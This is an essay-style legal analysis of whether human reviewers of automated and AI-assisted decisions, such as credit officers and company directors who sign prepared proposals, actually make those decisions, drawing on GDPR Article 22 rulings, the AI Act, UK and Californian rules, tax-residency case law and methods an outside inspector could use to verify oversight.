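In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided *OQ v Land Hessen*, which concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

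The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank would refuse a consumer's application "in almost all cases" if the score was too low. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

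The ruling is close to a test of AI influence because it concerns how much the score contributes to the decision, but the Court relied on evidence of how often the decision agreed with the score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its officers would have refused 90 of those 97 from the files alone, the score produced seven refusals, but if they would have refused only 30, it produced 67. The phrase "in almost all cases" describes both situations. The Court did not have to distinguish them because the lender's strong reliance on the score was already a premise of the question it was answering.

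It is also unclear how far the ruling covers software that a lender runs itself. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, and the gap it wanted to close is smaller when the same company calculates the score and refuses the loan. The more direct question is then whether the lender's own decision was "solely" automated.

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* warns that using a score as a knock-out criterion risks bringing it under Article 22. To avoid this, a lender must show an overall assessment in which the score plays only a supporting role, and documented human involvement may be part of that.

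The Austrian regulator applied the same principles in September 2025. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes how an energy supplier confirmed a consumer's online application, then rejected it within about a minute based on a score from the agency KSV1870. The regulator reconstructed the process, found no human involvement, and prohibited the agency from scoring the complainant for such automated decisions without consent. It had to reconstruct the process because speed alone proves little. The credit officer in the working example has only 63 seconds per file, so her rejections would arrive about as quickly.

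### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether review by Uber employees counted as human decision-making. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers demanded an explanation of the automated decisions behind the closures. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that employees in a specialist risk team then investigated and had to agree before closing an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was human decision-making.

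In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view and found the human involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualified the employees to judge these cases or what their investigation consisted of, and drivers had not had a proper chance to give their side first.

The appeal court's approach seems better. Agreement between two reviewers is good evidence only if they judge separately and know enough to disagree with the software. Two people like officer C would agree on every account. The court also expected Uber to back up its claim, which matters because drivers cannot see what happens inside a risk team.

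In the companion case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the district court found that software alone had made certain deductions from drivers' earnings, so the court had no human reviewer's work to assess. The appeal court ordered Ola to explain more about how it used drivers' data, including fraud scores and earnings profiles.

### Britain and California

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever judges this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which partly applies the AI influence test. The Act sets no threshold for how much profiling is too much. Ministers may specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement.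 The British regulator's draft guidance provides some criteria, namely actual impact, authority and training.

The Act also made it less important to prove that a human was involved. British companies may now let software make most significant decisions alone if they inform people and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British lender that gave applicants these safeguards has therefore not necessarily broken the law if it cannot prove its officer's involvement.

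California's privacy regulator has written the most exact definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. A business escapes them if there is human involvement, for which the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
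- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. These duties include telling people beforehand, explaining the decision on request and, with some exceptions, letting people opt out.

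An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, which would have worked much like the SCHUFA ruling. After the regulator removed that provision, a business could rely heavily on a score and still fall outside the rules, so long as a qualified person with authority reviewed it. The change makes the rules easier to apply, because a lender can check a reviewer's training and authority more easily than it can measure the score's influence. But it also removes the part of the test that might have caught officer C.

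### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not determine whether a person or a machine made a decision. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is generally high-risk, even if an officer signs the decisions.

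As appropriate to the system, the overseer must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

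Nearly everything on this list is an ability, so Article 14 combines the comprehension and veto tests. Awareness of automation bias comes closest to being more than an ability, but an officer can be aware of the bias and still defer to the system. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule requires an actual judgement and is meant to keep one person's deference from settling the matter.

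Article 14's starting date has moved. In March, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) wrote that legislators wanted to extend deadlines then set for August 2026. The European Commission had proposed delaying the rules for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council agreed on fixed dates on 7 May 2026, and Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. In *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the IAPP expected the changes to enter into force on 1 August, one day before the old deadline. Anyone judging a decision from late 2026 or 2027 will need to check the published date before relying on Article 14.

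The Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would make the article weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. The CJEU reads the present text as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Member states seem reluctant to change this. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations in February, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise dropped the weakening of Article 22. Unless Parliament and the member states agree otherwise, the existing wording still applies.

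### What an investigator should ask

None of these rules tells an investigator what to look at on a Monday morning in the lender's office. The Dutch regulator's consultation draft is more useful for this, although it warns against treating its questions as a checklist. The most revealing ones concern ordinary working conditions:

- Could the reviewer make the decision without the software? Officer B could not.
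- Does she have information that the software lacks, and may she use it? In one of the draft's examples, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the worker had a dentist's appointment.
- How long does she have, and must she complete a minimum number of files a day?
- Does she know how to reject a proposal? Another example has a manager who sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has ever shown the manager how to change it.
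- What happens to her if she disagrees? A handbook for Polish job centres pointed out that the system recorded every change. Staff were afraid of punishment for errors and rarely went against the software.
- Whose interests is she supposed to serve? An insurer's claims reviewers may have instructions not to favour policyholders too often.

The question about additional information is especially important because the Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider factors outside the software's data. An officer who sees only the software's figures can check its arithmetic but cannot discover that an old lease has ended.

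The draft also recommends tracking override rates (only as a starting point for further investigation), having reviewers make decisions before they see the output, and planting errors ("mystery shopping"). It sensibly warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from challenging the software, so a lender should be careful about how it uses the results.

Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that organisations presume the process is automated and design oversight accordingly. Its paper offers no legal interpretation, so this presumption does not bind a court, but it is reasonable to make the organisation show that people are really involved. An investigator could also ask whether the system passes unusual cases to a person. In the EDPS's example, software that assesses welfare claims should alert an official when someone's income records conflict with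 the income they declared. Without such alerts, the official has to find these cases among the routine ones.

Replies to the Dutch consultation show that even people who work with the law found parts of it unclear. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that respondents wanted more legal explanation of terms such as "decision", and that several asked what legal status the guidance would have. The regulator published the final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, describes the guidance as examples and questions to help organisations.

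Two weeks later the regulator used the guidance in a letter to the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst), which had more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases for attention. The oldest dated from the mid-1990s, and only a few used machine learning. The tax authority reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%. In the annexes to the letter, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the Dutch Data Protection Authority did not accept the first figure as proof of meaningful intervention and told the tax authority to assess whether the intervention was meaningful. In its reply, the tax authority acknowledged the regulator's concern that meaningful intervention was sometimes missing or not yet substantiated.

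The annexes also set an unusually demanding standard, under which a reviewer must be able to go against the algorithm and must actually do so when necessary. If time pressure or a confusing system prevents this, the decision may count as solely automated. The requirement to actually disagree when necessary is close to error sensitivity, which most of the other rules leave out.

| Rule or ruling | Closest test | Main gap |
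|---|---|---|
| European guidelines on Article 22 | Veto and comprehension, with some outcome dependence | "Actual influence" has no clear measure |
| SCHUFA | AI influence | A high rate of agreement may have innocent causes |
| Uber appeal ruling | Comprehension | Does not settle how thorough an investigation must be |
| UK Act | Left open, with AI influence as one factor | No threshold |
| California | Comprehension and veto | The reviewer need not be willing to disagree |
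| AI Act, Article 14 | Comprehension and veto | Concerns what overseers can do, not what they will do |
| Dutch letter to the tax authority | All three, including error sensitivity | Hard to prove from ordinary records |

### The four officers under two rules

SCHUFA and the Californian definition differ most clearly, so they make a useful comparison. Suppose an outside company supplies the lender's 400 proposals on an ordinary day, 20 of which are wrong. (In California, a federal financial-privacy law would take much of a real lender's data outside these rules, so the example only illustrates the definition.)

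| Officer | SCHUFA: does the lender draw strongly on the proposals? | California: is there human involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| A: understands, but nobody carries out her rejections | Yes. All 400 take effect | Probably not. Her authority exists only on paper |
| B: can reject, but does not understand | Probably. 380 take effect, and he picks the other 20 at random | No. He cannot interpret the output |
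| C: understands and can reject, but would approve anything | Yes. All 400 take effect | Probably. He understands the output, opens the file and has authority |
| D: checks, understands and would reject errors | Unclear. 380 take effect, but only after she has checked them | Yes |

The clearest disagreement is about C. A California regulator could argue that C does not really "analyse" anything, but on paper he looks much like D. Under SCHUFA, C's understanding makes no difference, because the proposals determine every outcome.

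D has the opposite problem. A regulator who looked only at how often the lender follows the proposals would find agreement in 95% of cases, and 100% on a day without errors, which could easily count as "almost all cases". The lender's best defence would be to argue that D would have reached the same decisions from the files alone, so the proposals did not determine them. The lender could support this by having her decide a random sample of files before she sees the proposals.

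The verdicts also have different consequences for applicants. If the lender employs C and California accepts his involvement, an applicant gets no notice, explanation or chance to opt out under these rules. Under SCHUFA, the applicant could ask the company that produced the proposals to explain the logic, unless a legal exception applies. The Dutch standard gives the best result for these four people because only D meets it, but an investigator would need evidence of how D responds to errors.

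### Does the law ask people to do the impossible?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks better definitions will not solve the underlying problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expect of human overseers with evidence of how people perform, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. Such policies may then do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the overseers.

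The Dutch draft also cites a warning from Green and the researcher Ben Wagner that reviewers may be blamed for damage caused by poor design or by the decision to use the software at all. Wagner studied content moderators who often had only a few seconds to judge each post on a large social network. He concluded that their presence served partly to suggest human agency where there was very little.

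In some jobs, people plausibly fail at oversight because organisations give them too little time, training and authority, but better conditions would not be enough everywhere. The physicians who still followed flawed advice after 20 hours of training had been free to ignore it. An organisation that relies on better conditions should therefore show that its own reviewers catch errors under its own conditions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends testing the process with reviewers before deployment. This fits Green's proposal, which would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, support any planned human oversight with evidence, and submit both to public review before they begin.

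Another reply is that accuracy is only part of a reviewer's job. The Dutch draft describes software that treats a very high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or draws the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. A reviewer who can phone the applicant may resolve such cases even if she is less accurate than the software on average. This is a good reason to keep people available for exceptions and complaints, but a much weaker one for having one officer sign 400 files a day.

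The oversight requirement can also be read as a limit on which systems organisations may use. If nobody can oversee a high-risk system effectively, it does not comply with Article 14, so the company should change it or not deploy it. This reading would answer much of Green's concern, but only if regulators check how overseers perform. If they accept a job description and a training certificate as evidence of oversight, the requirement could legitimise the system, as he fears.

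Green's objection seems strongest against Article 22, under which a reviewer's involvement can remove protections the applicant would otherwise have. A lender therefore benefits if a regulator mistakes an ineffective reviewer for an effective one. The AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight in addition to separate duties on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and appointing a credit officer does not release anyone from those duties.

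## How courts decide whether a director or official made the decision

Corporate groups, like lenders, can benefit when somebody accepts a signature as proof of a decision. A group may save millions in tax if a court accepts that directors in Jersey or Amsterdam decided to buy an asset, even though head office planned the purchase and its advisers drafted the documents. Tax judges have therefore often had to work out whether the people who signed a decision also made it.

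### Why tax law asks who decided

In several countries, including Britain, Australia and Ireland, a company can be resident for tax purposes wherever people exercise its "central management and control". HMRC's *Company residence*, a page from the British tax authority's manual, traces this rule to a 1906 case about the diamond company De Beers. De Beers had its head office and mines in South Africa, but most of its directors lived in England. At meetings in London, the directors decided how to sell the diamonds and what to do with the profits, and they controlled nearly all spending. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the company was resident in Britain. Lord Loreburn pointed out that otherwise a company run from England could escape tax simply by registering abroad.

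The rule concerns high-level decisions, which Chartered Accountants Ireland distinguishes from day-to-day operations. A group that wants a subsidiary to be resident abroad for tax will therefore usually appoint local directors, who meet there and sign the documents. This works if the directors make the decisions, but if they only sign, the subsidiary is resident wherever the real decision-maker is. Like a reviewer, they receive a proposal that someone else has prepared and expects them to approve.

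### Taking over, dictating and influencing

*Unit Construction Co Ltd v Bullock*, which the House of Lords decided in November 1959, concerned three Kenyan subsidiaries of a London company. Their rules required the directors to meet outside Britain. But the parent's managing director concluded that the subsidiaries' situation had become too serious to manage from Africa, and the London board took over. The local directors kept their posts but left all important matters, and many minor ones, to London.

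The House of Lords held that the subsidiaries were resident in Britain, although the takeover broke their own rules. (According to Tax Management India, the company itself had argued for British residence, so companies do not always want the foreign directors treated as the decision-makers.) Viscount Simonds reasoned that a business is no less managed in London "because it ought to be managed in Kenya". On this approach, a written power matters little if someone else decides. The same reasoning would go against a lender that gave officer A the authority to reject loans and then ignored her rejections.

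*Unit Construction* was a fairly easy case because the local directors did not pretend to act as a board. The Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually called *Wood v Holden*, was harder. A couple wanted to sell their chain of greeting-card shops. On the advice of the accountants Price Waterhouse, a dormant Dutch company called Eulalia bought about half the shares in July 1996 for £23.7 million and sold them three months later for £30.8 million. Eulalia's only director, a trust company belonging to the bank ABN AMRO, had held the post for five days when Eulalia agreed to buy. If Eulalia was resident in Britain, the couple owed about £12.3 million in tax.

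The commissioners who first heard the case found no record that ABN AMRO had considered how Price Waterhouse arrived at the price. They thought an "effective decision" required some minimum of information, and that ABN AMRO had merely gone along with the couple's wishes. The High Court reversed their ruling, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court.

Lord Justice Chadwick distinguished cases where outsiders usurp the directors' function, as in *Unit Construction*, from cases where the directors still act. In the second kind, an outsider may dictate the decision or only propose, advise and influence. He found no evidence that anyone had dictated to ABN AMRO, and thought it improbable that a major bank would let a client's advisers do so. He added that ill-informed decisions "remain management decisions". Another judge, Sir Christopher Staughton, emphasised that the director had the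 right and power to refuse, which is close to a veto test.

Chadwick's reasoning is weakest where he infers that ABN AMRO must have decided to sign because its representatives signed. Officer C also signs, so a signature alone doesn't show that the signer made the decision. The inference is more reasonable in a tax case, where the court only has to locate control, not show that anyone would have caught a bad price. ABN AMRO also had little reason to haggle, since Eulalia was buying from its own parent, which had lent it the money interest-free.

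### How much a director has to know

In *Wood v Holden*, the High Court judge, Mr Justice Park, accepted that directors who sign documents "mindlessly", without thinking what the documents are, probably do not control the company. There is a wide range between a mindless signature and an informed decision, and the First-tier Tribunal set out a scale for it in *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009). The last column of the table adds a comparison with a credit officer.

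| What the directors do and know | Did they decide? | Comparable credit officer |
|---|---|---|
| They sign a page without looking at the document | No | Clicks "approve" without opening the file |
| They know what they are signing, but lack the minimum information anyone would need to choose | No | Knows that it is a refusal but has no figures |
| They have that minimum and consider whether to sign, but know less than a reasonable director would need | Yes, though the decision is ill-informed | Considers the figure for housing costs but does not check the rents |
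| They have enough information for an informed decision | Yes | Reads the bank statements |

For a sale of shares, the minimum would include some knowledge of, or advice on, whether the price was sensible. This is a comprehension test with a very low threshold. The tribunal suggested that the commissioners in *Wood v Holden* had the second row in mind and the Court of Appeal had the third. That seems a plausible way to reconcile the two decisions, although a first-level tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts.

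The German businessman Dieter Bock held a large stake in Lonrho, a British conglomerate, through a Dutch company, Laerstate. He was one of Laerstate's two directors, and the tribunal found that he ran it to a substantial extent from Britain. He resigned on 30 August 1996, which left Johannes Trapman in the Netherlands as the only director. Over the next two months, Laerstate used an option that obliged the mining group Anglo American to buy its Lonrho shares for £258 million. Both men said Trapman had made the decision.

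The tribunal did not believe them. Laerstate had given notice on 24 September that it intended to use the option. Two days later, Bock wrote to Anglo's chief executive, recalling a telephone call in which he had said he would give this notice to sell "my shares". Laerstate could have completed the process on 9 October, but Trapman waited until 29 October, while Bock was still negotiating with Anglo. The tribunal thought an independent businessman would not have delayed a payment of £258 million by 20 days without a reason, and neither man gave one.

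The tribunal would have reached the opposite conclusion, despite Bock's influence, if it had accepted that he explained what he wanted and why, and that Trapman weighed the alternatives before agreeing. Their case was hurt by a claim of complete independence that Bock's own letter contradicted.

### Approving without considering the merits

In *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), the High Court of Australia considered companies whose directors lived abroad and supposedly met there. A Mr Borgas claimed to be the ultimate owner, but the trial judge found that his role was "fake" and that a Mr Gould in Sydney controlled the companies. The High Court unanimously upheld the ruling.

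Four of its judges asked whether a board considers a recommendation and adopts it in the company's interests, or "just mechanically implements directions". They saw no logical reason to treat cases where others take over the board's role differently when the directors hold meetings to act out the others' decisions. They said courts should not follow *Wood v Holden* if it allowed such cases to be treated differently.

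*Bywater* involved a pretence, but the directors in *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (Court of Appeal, 2020) were honest and took their work seriously. In 2004, a British property group wanted to increase the tax losses on assets that had fallen in value. The accountants PwC proposed that three new Jersey companies use the group's money to buy the assets for much more than they were worth. The companies would then become resident in Britain, and the group would sell the assets at a large loss. The group could save about £8 million, but only if the companies were resident in Jersey when they bought the assets.

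The three companies shared a board of three local professionals and the group's company secretary. Their first meeting lasted from about 11am to 4pm, with a break for lunch. The directors telephoned PwC about stamp duty and took legal advice in Britain and Jersey. Two weeks later, they approved the options to buy the assets, after noticing a discrepancy in the documents. They exercised the options on 12 July, and the local directors resigned on 20 July.

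The tribunal that first heard the case accepted that the directors knew what they were signing and would have refused to do anything unlawful. But it found no sign that they had discussed whether buying at an inflated price was a good idea for the companies or the group. The meeting notes suggested that they treated the parent's approval as an instruction, accompanied by the parent's assurance that the deal was beneficial. The tribunal reasoned that checking whether an action is lawful is only one part of deciding whether to take it.

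On appeal, the Upper Tribunal disagreed. It thought directors who were treating their approval as a formality would not have met for so long or asked about stamp duty. The companies had no employees and the deal did not harm any creditors, so the directors mainly had to consider the only shareholder, which obviously wanted the deal.

The Court of Appeal reinstated the first ruling. As Simmons & Simmons' *Central management and control and SPVs* (2020) summarises it, checking that the transactions were legal did not undermine the case that the directors had followed instructions. Hughes and Kanczula (2021), in *Definitely maybe*, warn that the judgment is a less useful guide to the test than it might have been. The companies had not filed a respondent's notice, which lets a party defending a ruling give additional reasons for upholding it.

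The Upper Tribunal's objection is serious, because it is hard to say what the directors should have discussed if only the shareholder's wishes mattered. But the objection also supports the first tribunal's view, because if the directors only had to decide whether the plan was legal, the parent had presumably decided the rest.

A credit officer could be in a similar position if she checked that each refusal complied with discrimination law but never asked whether the applicant could afford the loan. Her check could stop an unlawful refusal, but she would not have decided whether the nurse should get the €9,000.

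### Would the directors have refused?

In *Untelrab Ltd v McGregor* (1996), a subsidiary's board in Bermuda was ready to do what its parent asked. The commissioners still found the company resident in Bermuda, because the board used its discretion and would have refused an improper or unwise transaction. The board's willingness to refuse such transactions is very close to error sensitivity.

The tribunal in *Laerstate* considered the question unnecessary. It treated a willingness to refuse as only one example of how well-informed directors behave. It thought it might be more relevant if directors followed a shareholder's wishes and did something inadvisable, since this would suggest that the shareholder made the decision. That inference needs some care, because directors can also make bad decisions on their own.

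*Development Securities* shows that whether directors would refuse a bad proposal can depend on what is wrong with it. The Jersey directors would have refused an unlawful deal, but they apparently gave no thought to whether a lawful one was worth doing. They resemble an officer who reliably catches one type of error and misses another. A judge who asks only whether directors would refuse something "improper" may therefore miss the weakness that matters in the case.

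Courts cannot plant errors in past transactions, but they can check whether a director noticed the mistakes that real documents often contain. The Jersey directors noticed that an option notice did not match the option agreement, but they missed a statement in the parent's resolution that the parent had already received requests for money, which they had not yet sent. In *Laerstate*, Trapman signed a resolution in 1992 that described an outright purchase of 43 million shares as an option and omitted the options over another 45 million. The tribunal inferred that he knew about the deal only in general terms. Missing one mistake is weak evidence that a director did not understand a transaction, but missing several about the main terms would be hard to explain if the director had understood it.

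### A careless decision is still a decision

Directors can make a decision themselves and still be at fault for knowing too little when they made it. The best-known example is *Smith v Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had proposed selling the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share. The board met at short notice for about two hours. Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes, and the directors had neither a valuation study nor time to read the merger agreement. They approved the sale, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening without reading it.

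Under the business judgment rule, American courts normally presume that directors have informed themselves before they decide. The court held, by three votes to two, that Trans Union's directors had lost this protection because they had been grossly negligent. The sale price was nearly 50% above the market price, but the directors had not found out what the company was worth. The dissenting judges stressed the directors' experience and knowledge of the business. An expert may indeed need much less time than a newcomer, but even an expert needs to know the main terms.

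Nobody doubted that the directors had made the decision, so the court could hold them responsible for it. *Wood v Holden* is consistent with this, because Chadwick accepted that a decision could breach a director's duties and still be a management decision. These cases therefore set a low threshold of comprehension for having decided at all and a higher one for having decided with enough care. A credit officer who has only glanced at a file might meet only the lower threshold.

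Delaware changed its law in 1986 so that companies could protect their directors from paying damages for careless decisions.

### Officials and the limits on questioning them

Public officials also sign decisions that others have prepared. In the 1930s, the American secretary of agriculture capped the fees that firms could charge for trading livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that such an order would be invalid: "The one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the evidence and subordinates could analyse it, but the secretary had to consider it before deciding.

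Later in the dispute, the firms' lawyers questioned the secretary at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. In 1941 the Supreme Court said he should never have had to answer such questions. Courts do not question judges about how they reached a verdict, and the Supreme Court thought officials deserved similar respect.

The two rulings are hard to reconcile. An official must consider the evidence, but someone who suspects that he did not usually cannot question him about it. The 1941 rule makes sense because senior officials could otherwise spend much of their time explaining in court how they reached their decisions. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court recognised exceptions that allow courts to question officials if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or if the record does not adequately explain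 the decision.

British tax tribunals are much more willing to ask whether a director made the decision. The first hearing in *Development Securities* took ten days and included oral evidence from the directors. The taxpayer normally has to show that an assessment is wrong, but *Wood v Holden* held that the tax authority must produce evidence once the taxpayer presents a convincing case. The Amsterdam appeal court treated Uber's claim of human review in a similar way.

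### The evidence judges relied on

| Evidence | How judges used it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Supported a decision in *Wood v Holden*, but counted for little in *Laerstate* | They show consent, not thought |
| Typed minutes | The phrase "after consideration" shed no real light in *Development Securities* | Advisers may draft them in advance |
| Handwritten notes | Repeatedly mentioned an "instruction" in *Development Securities* | They are not a full transcript |
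| Letters and faxes | Showed that lawyers looked to Bock, not Trapman, for instructions in *Laerstate* | Some may be missing |
| Advice taken | Supported the director in *Wood v Holden*, but covered only legality in *Development Securities* | It may not address the main question |
| Dates and travel records | Contradicted documents in *Laerstate* about where people had signed them | They rarely show why someone signed |

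An administrator whom the directors considered accurate wrote the handwritten notes in *Development Securities*. The tribunal thought she was unlikely to have left out a discussion of why the deal was worthwhile, so it concluded that there had been none. In *Laerstate*, even a lawyers' bill was useful evidence, because Bock received it with an explanation and Trapman received it without one.

*Tax residency, corporate governance and directors’ decision-making* (2021), the law firm Carey Olsen's briefing on *Development Securities*, advises companies to make sure that directors really decide and that the minutes record how. This is good advice, but minutes become weaker evidence once companies know what judges look for in them. Notes, letters and bills written for other purposes are harder to stage.

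An earlier refusal would be especially good evidence of independence. Directors of a company that exists for a single transaction have few chances to refuse anything, which is partly why judges have had to ask what the directors would have done. An organisation whose reviewers have worked for years should have more evidence from past decisions.

### A board that approves an AI's proposals

None of these cases involved AI, so they apply to AI-assisted decisions only by analogy. Suppose an AI system proposes that a company sell one of its divisions for €40 million, and the board approves. Under *Wood v Holden*, the board has probably made the decision if it was free to refuse, because a proposal from software is more like advice than dictation. Under *Laerstate*, the directors would also need some idea of whether €40 million was a sensible price.

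*Development Securities* suggests that directors should consider the merits for themselves. If their only evidence that the price is fair is the AI's own statement, they are in much the same position as the Jersey directors, who relied on the parent's assurance about its own plan. An independent valuation or a director who knows the division well would help.

The analogy is weaker when a court has to find another decision-maker. In the tax cases, if the directors had not decided, some other person or company had. A court is unlikely to treat software as the real manager of a company. It might look instead to the people who chose or configured the software, or it might treat the board as the decision-maker because there was nobody else. Viscount Simonds faced a similar problem in *Unit Construction*, where ignoring London's role would have left a company that nobody managed. A ruling that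 the board decided because there was nobody else would be little evidence of how carefully it had reviewed the proposal.

It is also unclear whether directors could defend themselves by saying they relied on AI. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and suitably chosen experts. But the law refers to people, and in *Van Gorkom* the court refused to count the chief executive's presentation as such a report because he was poorly informed. A board might have a better defence if a qualified employee had checked the AI's analysis and could explain it.

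Judges would probably disagree about officer C. He can refuse, and nobody dictates to him, so under *Wood v Holden* he makes the decision. Under *Laerstate* and *Bywater* he probably does not, because he never considers whether to follow the proposal. His files would look much like officer D's, so a tribunal might have to question him to find out whether he had considered this. American courts usually do not allow such questioning of officials.

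## What an outside inspector could verify

A regulator who suspects that officer C never considers his files may be unable to question him under oath, and the lender holds most of the other evidence. A treaty inspector at an air base has the same problem, as does an investor who is about to buy a lender's loans and wants to know whether anyone reviewed them properly. None of these outsiders trusts the organisation, and how much they can establish depends on the access it gives them.

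### One decision and many decisions

In the table, cooperation means the lender lets an inspector read its logs, interview its staff and run tests. Without cooperation, the inspector has only public documents and whatever applicants or former employees reveal.

| Test | One decision, with cooperation | Many decisions, with cooperation | One decision, without cooperation | Many decisions, without cooperation |
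|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome dependence | Partly: trace her rejection, or reject a copy of the file | Yes: trace a sample of rejections | No | Only if an employee talks |
| AI influence | Partly: compare her verdicts before and after the proposal | Yes: withhold proposals at random | No | Agreement only |
| Error sensitivity | No: only a probability | Yes: plant errors | No | Partly: send test applications |
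| Comprehension | Partly: interview her about the file | Largely: test her on random files | No | Weak signs in letters |
| Veto | Largely: check rules, screen, deadline and button | Yes: add drills and a time budget | Clear failures only | Clear failures only |

To test outcome dependence, an inspector can trace an officer's rejection through the lender's systems to see what the applicant received. If the officer approved, the inspector has to reject a copy of the file and assume that the system would have treated the original the same way. Tracing a random sample of rejections would soon expose officer A's unread queue. An outsider without access sees only the letter to the applicant, which looks the same whether the officer approved the refusal or the lender ignored her objection. Even a thousand such letters would not reveal which happened, unless an employee disclosed what the officers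 had entered.

A verdict that a loan officer records before seeing the AI's proposal is only partial evidence of the AI's influence on that file, because recording it may make her more careful. Randomly withholding the proposal from some files measures the AI's average influence over many files. Without inside access, nobody can tell what the officer would have decided about one applicant if she had not seen the proposal. If many applicants get their scores from a credit agency and share them, an outsider can compare the scores with the lender's decisions, but this shows only how often the two agree.

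Error sensitivity is out of reach for a single decision from either position, because even a well-measured catch rate gives only a probability for one file. With access, planted errors provide that rate. Without it, an outsider could send in applications that the software tends to misjudge, for example from tenants who paid two rents in the month they moved. If many of them end in wrong refusals, the lender's process as a whole misses such errors. If they end in correct decisions, the software may have been right from the start, so the outsider learns little about the officer. (Inventing applicants may also be illegal for anyone but a regulator.)

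To test comprehension, an inspector could ask the officer an hour after her decision which rents the nurse pays. A good answer is only partial evidence, because she may have read the file only after hearing about the interview. Questions about 20 randomly chosen files would be harder to prepare for. An inspector without access has only the refusal letter as a sign of what she understood about one applicant, and software may have written it. Identical sentences in hundreds of letters would suggest that nobody wrote them individually, but a language model can easily vary the wording.

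The veto test is the easiest of the three to check if the inspector has access to the lender. Even for a single file, the inspector can examine the lender's rules, the officer's screen, the deadline and the "reject" button. The personal consequences of rejecting are harder to establish because they may depend on what a manager said informally. Over many files, the inspector can also run drills and calculate how much time officers have for each file.

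An outsider without access can find only clear failures of the veto test, so they can sometimes prove that a reviewer lacked control but hardly ever that she had it. If a refusal arrives two seconds after the nurse applies, no officer had time to stop it. If a lender with one credit officer reports 100,000 decisions a year, that officer has about 63 seconds for each.

### Statements, logs and time per file

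The weakest evidence is a signed statement, such as "a qualified officer reviewed every decision". It takes no effort to write, and the director who signs it may not know that it is false. A written reason for each decision may not be much better, because an officer can ask a language model for 400 different and sensible reasons. An inspector could check for this by asking the officer about a relevant fact in the file that her reason leaves out.

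Activity logs record which documents an officer opened and which buttons she pressed, so they are good for detecting failures. If she approved the nurse's refusal without opening the bank statements, she cannot have checked the rents in them.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a more secure kind of log for AI agents that write software. A signed record would link each code change to the agent's sessions, the person accountable for it and, optionally, the people who reviewed it. The proposal comes from the software company JFrog and describes a design, not a system in operation. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but not that its contents are true or complete, and that it does not prevent someone from deleting the record. The record identifies a reviewer by a login or an email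 address, which does not show that the person read anything.

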